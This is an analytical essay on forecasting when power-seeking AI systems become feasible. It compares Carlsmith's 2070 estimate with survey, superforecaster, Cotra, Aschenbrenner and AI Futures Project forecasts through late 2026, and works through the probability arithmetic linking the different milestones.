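How much Erdil's obstacle would delay APS systems depends on the kind of agency they need. Carlsmith's standard for planning is low enough that MuZero, a game-playing program, meets it. The obstacle would delay APS systems mainly if an AI has to manage long, messy projects to beat the best humans at tasks like business strategy. It might not delay a hacking system much, because a computer network is a tidier environment and provides quick feedback on whether an attack worked.

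Transformative AI takes longer still because people have to put the AI to use. In *The Economics of Growth*, the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt note that inventions such as the steam engine and the electric dynamo required costly restructuring and that such inventions can even reduce output at first. The blogger Scott Alexander makes a similar argument about AI in *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs will be followed within four years by AI that clearly surpasses the greatest human minds in nine fields out of ten. He expects the first kind to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so the second would probably arrive before businesses had fully adopted the first.

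The order of APS systems and transformative AI can still reverse if someone dates transformative AI differently. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a hypothetical case in which the AI of 2025 would transform the world within ten years even if progress stopped, while the AI of 2026 would do it within one year. The 2026 system brings about the change, although the 2025 system could have done so. Some forecasters thought that the AI they already had would eventually be transformative. By that standard, transformative AI came before APS systems, even though the economic growth would come after them.

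### Which target is harder to forecast

The workshop notes also contained the claim that APS systems are less well understood and more poorly forecast than AGI. A reader disagreed in the comments, arguing that AGI was the worse target because nobody agrees what it means, and because an AI that exactly matches every human ability will never exist and isn't needed for a catastrophe. He conceded that Carlsmith's concept was also too vague and that people interpret the six premises very differently, but he found the concept more relevant to the danger.

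The organiser replied that he had been thinking of particular definitions of AGI, such as the Turing tests on Metaculus. He also meant Epoch AI's "Direct Approach", which estimates when AI could predict an expert's writing almost without error. He accepted that this is really a forecast of AI that can imitate expert writers, and that getting from there to a takeover requires many more assumptions.

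Forecasters can agree on whether an AI has passed a two-hour test, and many people have made forecasts about such tests. There is no similar agreement on what counts as AGI. *Levels of AGI* (2023) discusses nine prominent definitions, starting with the Turing test, before proposing another.

The problem has become worse as AI has improved. Helen Toner pointed out in *The term AGI is almost useless* (2026) that different definitions of AGI could be met at very different times, because AI is very good at some things and bad at others. She noted that serious people had announced the arrival of AGI in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others thought it was at least a decade away. People can also disagree about whether a model meets a particular definition. OpenAI describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and the commentator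 Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, basically met that description. A writer for Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter that Cotra edits, disagreed, saying the model couldn't do some useful things that people do, such as running a vending machine at a profit.

"More poorly forecast" could also mean less accurately forecast, but there is no evidence for that, because nobody in 2023 could check a forecast about 2070, whichever milestone it was for. There were certainly fewer forecasts of APS systems, and several of Carlsmith's reviewers were unsure what he meant. The workshop participants wanted to break "advanced capabilities" into measurable skills, such as hacking, economic manipulation and spreading propaganda. That would make forecasts easier to score and to compare between people.

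The organiser's other reason was that sceptics might accept AGI and still doubt that anyone would build APS systems. This is a fair worry about Carlsmith's overall argument, but it applies mostly to his second premise, on incentives, because the timelines premise only requires that people could build such systems.

### Forecasts of one milestone in place of another

Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record in online tournaments, published forecasts about AI in September 2022. Its members had spent several weekly meetings discussing Carlsmith's report section by section, and most of them had at least read it. But they didn't publish a date or probability for APS systems. These were the group's answers, from 11 forecasters:

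| Question | Combined answer | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 45–80% |
| Transformative AI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 45–99.5% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 3–91.5% |

To combine the answers, the group removed the highest and the lowest, converted the rest to odds and took the geometric mean. For example, if the remaining forecasts were 10, 50 and 80 percent, the odds would be 1/9, 1 and 4. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of 43 percent.

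APS systems appear only in the last question, as part of its condition. Readers looking for Samotsvety's view of the timelines premise will probably use one of the first three rows instead, which differ less than their labels suggest. Samotsvety used the Future Fund's definition of AGI, which includes AI that transforms the world without doing every job, so "AGI" here is close to what others call transformative AI.

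It may seem odd that transformative AI got a higher probability than AGI for the same year. The condition could explain this. If there is a 10 percent chance that some catastrophe prevents transformative AI, then

0.81 × 0.90 ≈ 0.73

and an 81 percent chance barring catastrophe becomes a 73 percent chance overall. Samotsvety didn't publish a figure for such catastrophes, so this is only one possible explanation.

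In January 2023, at Epoch AI's request, the group forecast AGI again, this time defined as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a human in the top 5 percent who has access to experts (Samotsvety, 2023). *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports the group's probabilities as 31 percent by 2030, 63 percent by 2050 and 81 percent by 2100. In September 2022 the group had given 32 percent, about the same as its new figure for 2030, for 2042. The date for a roughly one-in-three chance had moved about 12 years earlier in four months, but ChatGPT had come out in between and the definition had changed, so the shift can't be read purely as an update about AI progress. When a critic objected that judges might still be able to spot an AI long after it could take over the world, the group said it had told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather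 than its exact wording.

A health economist who writes as Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk for an entry in the Future Fund's competition. Of these, 14 considered themselves at least marginally expert. Froolow used Carlsmith's argument as the framework, but he asked for the year in which AGI would be invented, whereas Carlsmith gives a probability that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The next question was still about incentives to build APS systems. The change suited the competition, which was about what happens once AGI exists. However, treating the answers as estimates of Carlsmith's first premise confuses the invention of AGI with the feasibility of APS systems.

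Seven respondents gave a year after 2070 and three gave 2070 exactly. If all 42 respondents answered, 35 of them, or 83 percent, expected AGI by the end of 2070. This share can differ from the probability that respondents would assign to AGI by then. For example, if all 42 had a best guess of 2060 but saw only a 55 percent chance of AGI by 2070, the share would be 100 percent. One respondent gave a year in the past and explained that this was deliberate because they thought AGI already existed.

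The substitution also happens in the other direction. *AI probability trees*, a popular summary of Carlsmith's argument, describes his 65 percent as the chance of "Carlsmith's version of AGI by 2070". A reader who knows only the summary could easily compare that figure with forecasts of machines that can do every job.

### How much the wording changes the answer

The clearest evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants worked in teams and had incentives to forecast accurately and explain themselves well. Afterwards, from November 2022 to February 2023, the institute sent them a survey without teamwork or incentives. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives these medians for the superforecasters:

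| Event | Where the institute asked | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test and three other tests | Tournament | 50% by 2060 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | Tournament | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| AGI exists | Follow-up survey | 13% by 2070 |
| Transformative AI exists | Follow-up survey | 3.8% by 2070 |

The other three tests were answering questions from many fields, solving programming problems like those in job interviews, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most about 100 hours of play.

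The survey defined AGI much as the Future Fund did: either cheap AI can fully replace human labour, or AI brings about an equally profound transformation. It defined transformative AI as any scenario in which world real GDP in some year is more than 15 percent above the highest figure for any earlier full year. Because the comparison is with the previous peak, a rapid recovery from a slump doesn't count. A takeover that wrecks the economy doesn't count either, a problem Barnett had addressed in another Metaculus question. That question asked when world energy use would exceed 130 percent of every earlier year's, since an AI that seized the world's resources might use far more energy even while GDP collapsed.

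The two survey figures are the fairest comparison, because the same superforecasters gave both under the same conditions. Their median was more than two-thirds lower for growth of over 15 percent than for AGI. The experts' median fell much less, from 25 to 16 percent, and the median for the AI specialists among them fell from 20 to 15 percent. The superforecasters were more doubtful than the experts about AI, and they also seem to have been much more doubtful that AI able to replace human labour would soon make the economy grow that fast.

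It is harder to tell how much of the gap between the tests and AGI comes from wording. The tournament's median of 2060 for the tests means at least a 50 percent chance by 2070, nearly four times the survey's 13 percent for AGI, but the tournament also gave people more time, teammates and a reason to be careful. Fewer than half of those who completed the survey had forecast the tests. The researchers found nearly the same tournament medians among people who also did the survey, so a difference in who took part probably isn't the main reason for the gap.

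Some of the superforecasters' answers conflict whatever definitions are used. About 26 percent of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, yet 38 percent agreed that it would arise within 50 years (by 2072). Their median chance of growth above 15 percent was 3.8 percent by 2070 but 3 percent by 2100. A longer period can't make the event less likely, so if the same people answered both questions, at least one forecaster was inconsistent. The 3.8 percent figure therefore shouldn't be treated as precise.

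### When another forecast limits the APS date

When using a forecast of another milestone to estimate when APS systems become feasible, it helps to ask whether either could happen without the other. Let A(t) be the probability that APS systems are feasible by year t, and M(t) the probability that the other milestone has happened by then.

- If M can't happen unless APS systems are feasible, then A(t) ≥ M(t), and the forecast is a floor.
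- If APS systems can't be feasible until M has happened, then A(t) ≤ M(t), and the forecast is a ceiling.
- If either can happen without the other, M(t) alone gives neither a floor nor a ceiling.

The probability a forecaster can consistently give APS systems therefore depends on the order in which they expect the milestones to arrive. The tournament's battery of tests can serve as a rough stand-in for Barnett's kind of AGI, with at least a 50 percent chance that AI passes it by 2070. A forecaster who is sure that APS systems will come before AI can pass such tests must give APS systems at least a 50 percent chance by then. One who accepts Barnett's reported order gets a floor of 3.8 percent, from transformative AI, and a ceiling somewhere above 50 percent, which rules out very little.

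Usually the order of the two milestones is likely but not certain. The forecaster then has to estimate a, the chance that APS systems are feasible by year t if the other milestone has happened, and b, the chance if it hasn't. Turning Cotra's forecast into one of APS systems requires the same two judgements.

A(t) = a × M(t) + b × (1 − M(t))

The survey's forecast for AGI by 2070 was 13 percent. AI that can replace all human labour could very probably also plan strategically, so a, the chance of APS systems by 2070 if AGI arrives by then, is assumed here to be 95 percent. If b, the chance of APS systems by 2070 without AGI, is 10 percent, the overall chance of APS systems is 21 percent. If b is 60 percent, the overall chance is 65 percent, the same as Carlsmith's estimate. When the forecast for a demanding kind of AGI is this low, the chance of APS systems depends almost entirely on b, which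 the survey didn't cover.

This is a common situation. The hacking program shows that APS systems don't require AGI or transformative AI, so forecasts of those milestones can't provide a strict ceiling. At best they provide floors, and low floors aren't evidence of late dates. (They may still reveal that the forecaster expects slow progress in general, which is a reason to guess that this person would give a lower b.)

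Ceilings have to come from things that every APS system needs. One is AI that outperforms the best humans at some kind of work that brings power. The measurable skills that the workshop proposed would be useful here, but the ceiling is the chance that AI masters at least one of them, not the average. If the chances for three skills are 30, 40 and 50 percent and they are independent, the chance of at least one is

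1 − 0.70 × 0.60 × 0.50 = 79 percent

If the skills tend to arrive together, the figure could be as low as 50 percent. The list also has to include every qualifying skill, or an APS system could arrive through one it omits.

Forecasters also have to check the conditions attached to forecasts before comparing them. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* recommends that surveys specify whether respondents should assume that no catastrophe comes first, and in some cases whether they should forecast when something happens or when it becomes feasible. A probability that assumes no catastrophe has to be multiplied by the chance of avoiding one before it can serve as a lower bound. The probability that something will exist by a given date is a lower bound on the probability that it will be feasible by then, but it can be far too low if people might choose not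 to build it.

Comparing these forecasts also requires adjusting for their dates. If transformative AI always comes at least ten years after APS systems become feasible, the probability of APS systems by 2070 is at least as high as the probability of transformative AI by 2080. Without such a delay, a forecast for a later year doesn't set a minimum for an earlier one.

Samotsvety's September forecast of a 32 percent chance of AGI within 20 years therefore helps set a lower bound for APS systems. It concerns AI that transforms the world, so for someone who thinks APS systems would be feasible in 90 percent of such cases, the lower bound is about 29 percent for 2042, and also for 2070. The group's 25 percent chance of a misaligned takeover is also a lower bound, since an AI that takes over the world must be an APS system or something very close to one, but it applies only to 2100 and only if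 no catastrophe comes first. The January forecast of 63 percent by 2050 is the highest of these numbers, but it is for a Turing test. Converting it into a forecast for APS systems requires an estimate of how often an AI that can pass for an expert could also gain power by planning.

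## 2022 to 2024: forecasters revise their dates

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his estimate of the total risk from about 5 percent to more than 10 percent. He gave no new probabilities for the six premises, so it is unclear from the note whether he still thought APS systems had a 65 percent chance of being feasible by 2070.

Earlier dates alone could have taken the total only to 7.9 percent. To reach 10 percent, his other five probabilities would have to multiply to this much:

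| Probability that APS systems are feasible by 2070 | Product of the other five premises for a 10% total |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 65% | 15.4% |
| 80% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 10% |

If he kept the 65 percent, the product of the other five estimates must have roughly doubled since 2021. He could even have become less confident about timelines and still reached the new total.

He explained the change in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023). His 2021 estimates of 5 percent for the total risk and 65 percent for the timelines premise imply a risk of only about 8 percent if such systems arrive. Soon after publishing the report, he realised that he would be far more frightened than that if he were faced with a machine that was better than humans at science, strategy and persuasion. The essay treats the 65 percent as the chance that people develop the systems, although the premise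 only says that they could. If APS systems are feasible and people also have strong incentives to build them, his 2021 numbers imply a risk of about 10 percent. His explanation doesn't require a new view of when such systems will become feasible.

Carlsmith's later wording on timelines is vaguer. In March 2023 he announced an abridged version of the report in *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He quoted from its conclusion, in which he thought it more likely than not that powerful AI agents would become possible and financially feasible "within my lifetime". That wording is consistent with the report's 65 percent estimate, but also with 55 or 90 percent. The abridged version was for *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), an Oxford University Press collection, and Thorstad's restatement of the 2025 argument still uses the 2070 deadline.

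### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Carlsmith noticed that people often become much more worried about AI when a new model such as GPT-4 comes out. The added worry makes sense if the model is better than they expected. But some of them had expected AI to improve quickly, and could have asked themselves beforehand how they would react.

Carlsmith thinks rational forecasters can sometimes predict the direction of their next revision. If you are 99 percent sure that a candidate has won an election and are about to read the result in the newspaper, you should be 99 percent sure that your confidence will rise. But it can rise by only one point, and in the one case in a hundred where the candidate lost, it will fall by 99, so the average change is zero. Consistency requires only that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities you might hold later, weighted by how likely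 you think each one is.

The same rule applies to timelines. Imagine a forecaster who gives APS systems 65 percent by 2070 and thinks there is a 60 percent chance of fast progress over the next five years. After fast progress the forecaster would be at 75 percent, and after slow progress at 50:

0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 50% = 65%

This forecaster knows the estimate will probably rise but has no reason to change it now. It would be a mistake to expect 75 percent after fast progress and an unchanged 65 percent after slow progress. Weighted by the likelihood of each outcome, those estimates average 71 percent, so the current estimate should already be 71 percent.

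Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because they can accept something in the abstract without feeling that it is real. In his example, someone thinks there is an 80 percent chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If they saw such a model, they would put the risk of catastrophe at 50 percent, and otherwise at 10 percent. Their estimate today should therefore be 42 percent. But because GPT-6 seems far away, they guess that seeing a scary smart model would take them only to 20 percent, and they answer 18. They would also make bad bets. Suppose a ticket pays $100 in a catastrophe. They would agree now to sell it for $30 if GPT-6 is scary smart, because they expect to value it at $20 by then, but they would actually value it at $50.

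He had seen this in himself. He had expected language models to improve fast and had no theory that predicted the trends would stop, but part of him was still surprised when he tried the latest ones. In April 2023 he saw a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt himself taking more seriously the idea that he lives in a simulation, even though a friend had predicted such things months earlier and he hadn't doubted the prediction.

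People's reactions to seeing something up close aren't always more accurate than their earlier estimates. Someone with a phobia of flying will think a crash is much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't raise their estimate beforehand because of that. Carlsmith says that whether to trust such reactions in advance is a judgement call, and he mostly trusts his future self, who will have more data.

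The averaging rule also means you should never think there is more than a 1 in x chance that your probability will grow x-fold. Wallace gave APS systems a 10 percent chance by 2070, so he should have thought it at most 50 percent likely that his estimate would ever reach 20 percent. Carlsmith's estimate of the total risk more than doubled soon after he published it, which he should have considered less than 50 percent likely in 2021. He wasn't sure he had seen enough worrying evidence to justify the change, and acknowledged that he may just have been wrong before.

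Some increases in worry are justified by new information about dates. Katja Grace, who runs the surveys of AI researchers, offered Carlsmith this comparison. You are in a boat, and there is an 80 percent chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, there is a 10 percent chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk is 8 percent. If there is no waterfall, you will see a sign saying so after a mile. When no sign appears, your risk rises to 10 percent. It shouldn't jump to 50, because the missing sign is not evidence about the waterfall's size. Similarly, as it becomes certain that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, Carlsmith's 2021 total should climb from 5.1 towards 7.9 percent.

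Carlsmith didn't want people to apply any of this too strictly. Most people haven't worked out a probability distribution over their future opinions, and someone who discovers that an old estimate was far too low should just change it.

The rule applies to probabilities for a fixed year, and median dates need not follow it. Someone who puts the chance at about 2.1 percent every year always has a median a little over 32 years away. Each year that passes without such AI moves that median date a year later, which this person can predict with near certainty. Median dates therefore tend to drift later when there is no news, but in the early 2020s many of them moved earlier.

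### Cotra moves her median to 2040

In August 2022 Cotra brought her median date for transformative AI forward by about ten years:

| Probability of transformative AI | Her view in 2020 | Her view in August 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | about 2050 |

Stein-Perlman (2022) announced the change under the title *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*. A reader suggested adding the 15 percent probability of TAI by 2030 to the title, so that nobody would think the world was safe until 2040.

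Cotra raised her probability that transformative AI arrives by 2036 from 15 to 35 percent. She calculated that this change is right if everything she had seen and rethought since 2020 was about three times as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by then as in one where it doesn't.

Her reasons matter for forecasts of APS systems because the most important one was partly a change in what she was forecasting. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most machine learning research and engineering would be enough, because it would speed up AI progress many times over. For example, if developers would need ten years to build an AI scientist on their own, AI assistants that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year.

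One reader objected that researchers often have to wait for computing power, and that automating the researchers wouldn't change this. The reader added that much of the surprising recent progress on benchmarks had come from simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with massive computation. If AI assistants made the developers only three times faster, the ten years would shrink to a little over three.

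Some of Cotra's revision carries over to APS systems, though probably not all of it. Machine learning research is a kind of science and engineering, both of which are on Carlsmith's list of tasks that confer power, so an AI that did it better than the best humans would have advanced capabilities. If it also sped up the rest of AI research, systems that plan strategically would presumably arrive sooner too. Cotra's redefinition of transformative AI is not by itself a reason to change the dates for APS systems.

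Her next reasons were that such a model might need less training than she had assumed. In her 2020 model, the computation required for training is proportional to the "effective horizon length", roughly how long the AI has to act before it gets useful feedback. She had thought that a transformative model would need to learn new skills as efficiently as a human does, and that training it to do so would take horizons of several hours. By 2022 she thought that an AI which only had to help develop better AI could do without this ability. She also gave more weight to the possibility that a scaled-up language model would be enough. A language model's horizon is about one second, while her shortest category in 2020 had averaged about 32 seconds, so this difference alone reduces the required computation by a factor of about 32.

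Evidence from the two years since the report came further down her list. Deep learning had kept improving with scale when it could have stalled, and on some benchmarks it had improved faster than forecasters predicted. Cotra also found that a dollar could buy nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. Effective computation in her model grew about 3.6-fold a year, so the correction equals less than two years of growth.

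Some evidence pushed Cotra toward later dates. She was surprised that companies weren't selling more products based on language models, though ChatGPT came out less than four months later. She also thought a DeepMind paper on a model called Chinchilla implied that training would take more data than she had assumed. Readers argued that a more efficient way to train models should bring the date forward. The effect on the date depends on whether a forecast starts from model size or from performance. Cotra had started from a model size based on the human brain, and a model of that size now needed more data. Someone who starts from a certain level of performance would conclude that developers could reach it with less computation.

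Cotra suspected that her revision was too small, because people might think less of her earlier work if she changed her mind a lot. But she also saw pressures toward a larger revision, since most of her friends expected AI soon, and for two years she had constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

In hindsight, at least one change was too small. A reader of the 2022 post, who had heard that algorithms were doubling in efficiency closer to every year, asked whether she still assumed a doubling time of two and a half years. Her assumption works out to about 30 percent a year, but the actual improvement was about 200 percent, according to Astral Codex Ten, although her forecasts of spending and chip prices held up well. Even doubling every year would have shortened the time her model needed for a trillionfold increase in effective computation from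 22 years to 16.

The revision changed her probability for 2070 much less. Her 2020 forecast reached 60 percent around 2064, so it was presumably in the low or middle 60s for 2070. Her 2022 forecast reached 60 percent by 2050, but she expected the curve to flatten after that. She wrote that spending on AI was growing too fast to sustain for decades, so the yearly chance would fall if the boom didn't produce transformative AI. If she was wrong about most of the models behind her early dates, she expected her probability to climb only very slowly to 75 percent. Her 2022 probability for 2070 was therefore probably between 60 and 75 percent, close to the figure Carlsmith took from her in 2021.

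### Aschenbrenner and AGI by 2027

Aschenbrenner's change looks much bigger. In 2021 he gave a 25 percent chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070. In June 2024, after working at OpenAI, he published the essay series *Situational Awareness*, in which he argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. By AGI he meant models that could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.

He compared GPT-2, from 2019, with a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, with a smart high-school student, and expected a similar jump by 2027. He extrapolated from two trends. The computation used in training was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding roughly another factor of three. Together these come to about tenfold a year, close to the rate that Astral Codex Ten later reported for the early 2020s and far above the rate in Cotra's 2020 model.

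He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his term for removing limitations that keep a model from using abilities it already has. A chatbot could become an agent that uses a computer, thinks about a problem for much longer, and plans and corrects its own work. He had earlier doubts about long-range planning, but by 2024 he expected developers to manage the step from chatbot to agent within a few years, and automated AI research to lead to superintelligence soon afterwards.

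The essays don't give a new probability for APS systems by 2070, because "strikingly plausible" isn't a number and AGI is a different milestone. But it is hard to see how someone who takes AGI by 2027 this seriously could stay near 25 percent for a date 43 years later. Suppose he had moved to 90 percent. By Carlsmith's rule, he should have given that move at most a 28 percent chance in 2021, so it would be unlikely but wouldn't prove his earlier forecast unreasonable. It would require evidence or rethinking that was 27 times as likely if APS systems will be feasible by 2070 as if they won't.

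### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts repeated its survey of AI researchers in the summer of 2022 and again in the autumn of 2023. Both surveys again asked about HLMI, the milestone that covers every task. In 2022, 738 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences took part. The 2023 survey, which *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes, covered six leading publication venues and had 2,778 participants. These are the years by which the combined forecasts reached 50 percent:

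| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

(In Epoch AI's comparison of forecasts, the 2022 date for HLMI is 2059.)

The date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022 and by 13 years between 2022 and 2023. GPT-3 and major progress in predicting protein structures came in the first period, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came in the second. The two milestones were still 69 years apart in 2023, so the problem with the wording remained. Epoch AI gave the 2022 survey only 8 percent of the weight when it combined forecasts based on judgement.

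The wider range of venues may explain some of the change, since researchers from different parts of the field can have different expectations, but it seems unlikely to explain most of it. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report became more confident over roughly the same months, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave everyone an obvious reason to reconsider.

It is less clear how much of this should have surprised forecasters. Carlsmith notes that by 2020 at the latest, researchers had published scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more computation and data. People who took these seriously had reason to expect something like GPT-4. But a commenter on his essay recalled a respectable argument for the opposite conclusion. In 2018 OpenAI had reported that the computation used in the largest training runs was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate a single run would cost about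 $1 trillion by 2025, so either AGI would come first or progress would soon have to slow. The doubling time later turned out to be closer to six to ten months, and models gained more from extra computation than the early scaling laws had predicted. Progress could therefore continue for much longer than the 2018 trend had suggested, but this was not obvious from the evidence available then.

The surveyed researchers seem to have reacted late, though. *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that in 2023 they still didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until 2025, although models could arguably do it already. Because this error was about existing systems, the difficulty of predicting the future doesn't easily explain it. The error suggests that many respondents weren't following language models closely, and that the 2023 dates may still have been too late.

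Cotra revised her forecast for a different reason. She published the revision before ChatGPT came out, and attributed it more to rethinking, including a lower bar for transformative AI, than to anything that had happened since 2020. The averaging rule fits this kind of change badly, because it describes people who learn new facts, and she had mostly noticed things she could in principle have worked out before.

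As with Cotra's forecast, the surveys' new dates change the probability for 2070 less than the probabilities for the decades before it. Epoch AI lists the 2022 survey's combined forecast as 40 percent by 2050 and 74 percent by 2100. Drawing a straight line between 50 percent in 2059 and 74 percent in 2100 gives about 56 percent by 2070. If the 2023 forecast had the same shape but came 12 or 13 years earlier, it would give about 64 percent by 2070, a rise of about 8 points.

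A change of that strength would raise Carlsmith's 65 percent to about 72 percent, but Aschenbrenner's 25 percent to only about 32, so the general shift in researchers' forecasts can't account for Aschenbrenner's change. He seems to have changed his mind about planning as well, which the surveys didn't ask about.

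## 2025 to December 2026: current forecasts and the 2070 estimates

Nobody seems to have published a new probability for the timelines premise since the superforecasters' 80 percent in 2023. Forecasters now focus on other milestones, especially the automation of AI research, and give much closer dates. In November 2026, a group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's reviewers, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Carlsmith's probability for APS systems by 2070 was 65 percent, the top of that range.

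Carlsmith has kept writing about AI, apparently without giving a new date. He left Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help Anthropic design the character of its model Claude. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in the double digits. That is consistent with his 2022 estimate of over 10 percent, but we can infer little about timelines from either figure. He wrote of frontier models starting to reach "increasingly superhuman levels of capability", so he doesn't seem to have expected a long wait. But he also hoped that AI would turn out to be more "normal", at least in the near term.

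After joining Anthropic, Carlsmith argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that people should try hard to be able to slow or stop AI development when safety requires it. He was fairly pessimistic about regulation within one country, and even more so about international restraint. A ban wouldn't affect the timelines premise if engineers already knew how to build APS systems, but an earlier halt to research would delay feasibility. Some of the most prominent current forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

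### Automating AI research

Kokotajlo and Lifland work at the AI Futures Project, which publishes the most detailed of these forecasts. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI progresses from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median dates were somewhat later. For example, someone could give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still have a median of 2030 because the chances for later years add up.

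The group now forecasts three main milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** roughly, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group also uses this as its definition of AGI.

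| Forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

The dates had been moving the other way before that. Lifland's median for AGI went from 2033 in July 2025 to 2035 that November.

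The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April mostly with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR estimates an AI's "time horizon", the time a human expert would need for software tasks that the AI can complete with a given reliability. New models had kept to a fast trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5.

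Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an Automated Coder. He had thought it would need to succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person three years, but he reduced this to one year because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. Cutting the requirement to a third removes about 1.6 doublings, or about six months if each doubling takes four months. His median moved by a little over a year, so a good part of the change came from the lower requirement. Cotra's 2022 revision had a similar cause.

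In August the group introduced another method, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, started from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no benefit, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at regular intervals:

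months to go = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months. Reaching an Automated Coder would then take log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is 21 months, which gives May 2028. His overall median was six months earlier. The authors also used time horizons and company revenue, and they expected uplift to grow somewhat faster than this formula assumes.

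Estimates of the current uplift vary widely. METR found 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, but thought these figures were too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees, who may well overestimate the benefit, reported an average of 4 in an April survey. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, an uplift of 1.2 gives a date in spring 2029 and an uplift of 4 gives one in autumn 2027. The gain is 15 times as large on the second estimate (3 rather than 0.2), but the dates are only about 20 months apart because the forecast has the gain doubling quickly, and a fifteenfold increase takes fewer than four doublings. The date therefore depends more on the assumption that the doublings continue than on which estimate of current uplift is used.

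The authors' full forecasts for an Automated Coder, assuming that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, were:

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland gave about even odds that an Automated Coder would arrive by January 2030, but a 10 percent chance that it would take until after October 2070.

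### The November 2026 revision

METR then estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speed-up by November.

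All of the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down much. For Lifland this is a drastic change, since in August he hadn't expected even an Automated Coder until 2030. The group extrapolated in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
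| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI multiplies their labour | Mid 2028 |
| Extend the trend in how far Anthropic has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on an index of AI capability | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson, who wrote the 2021 study of AI timelines | Sometime in 2027 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

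Davidson's model gives this date only if better software can sustain very rapid progress without more hardware.

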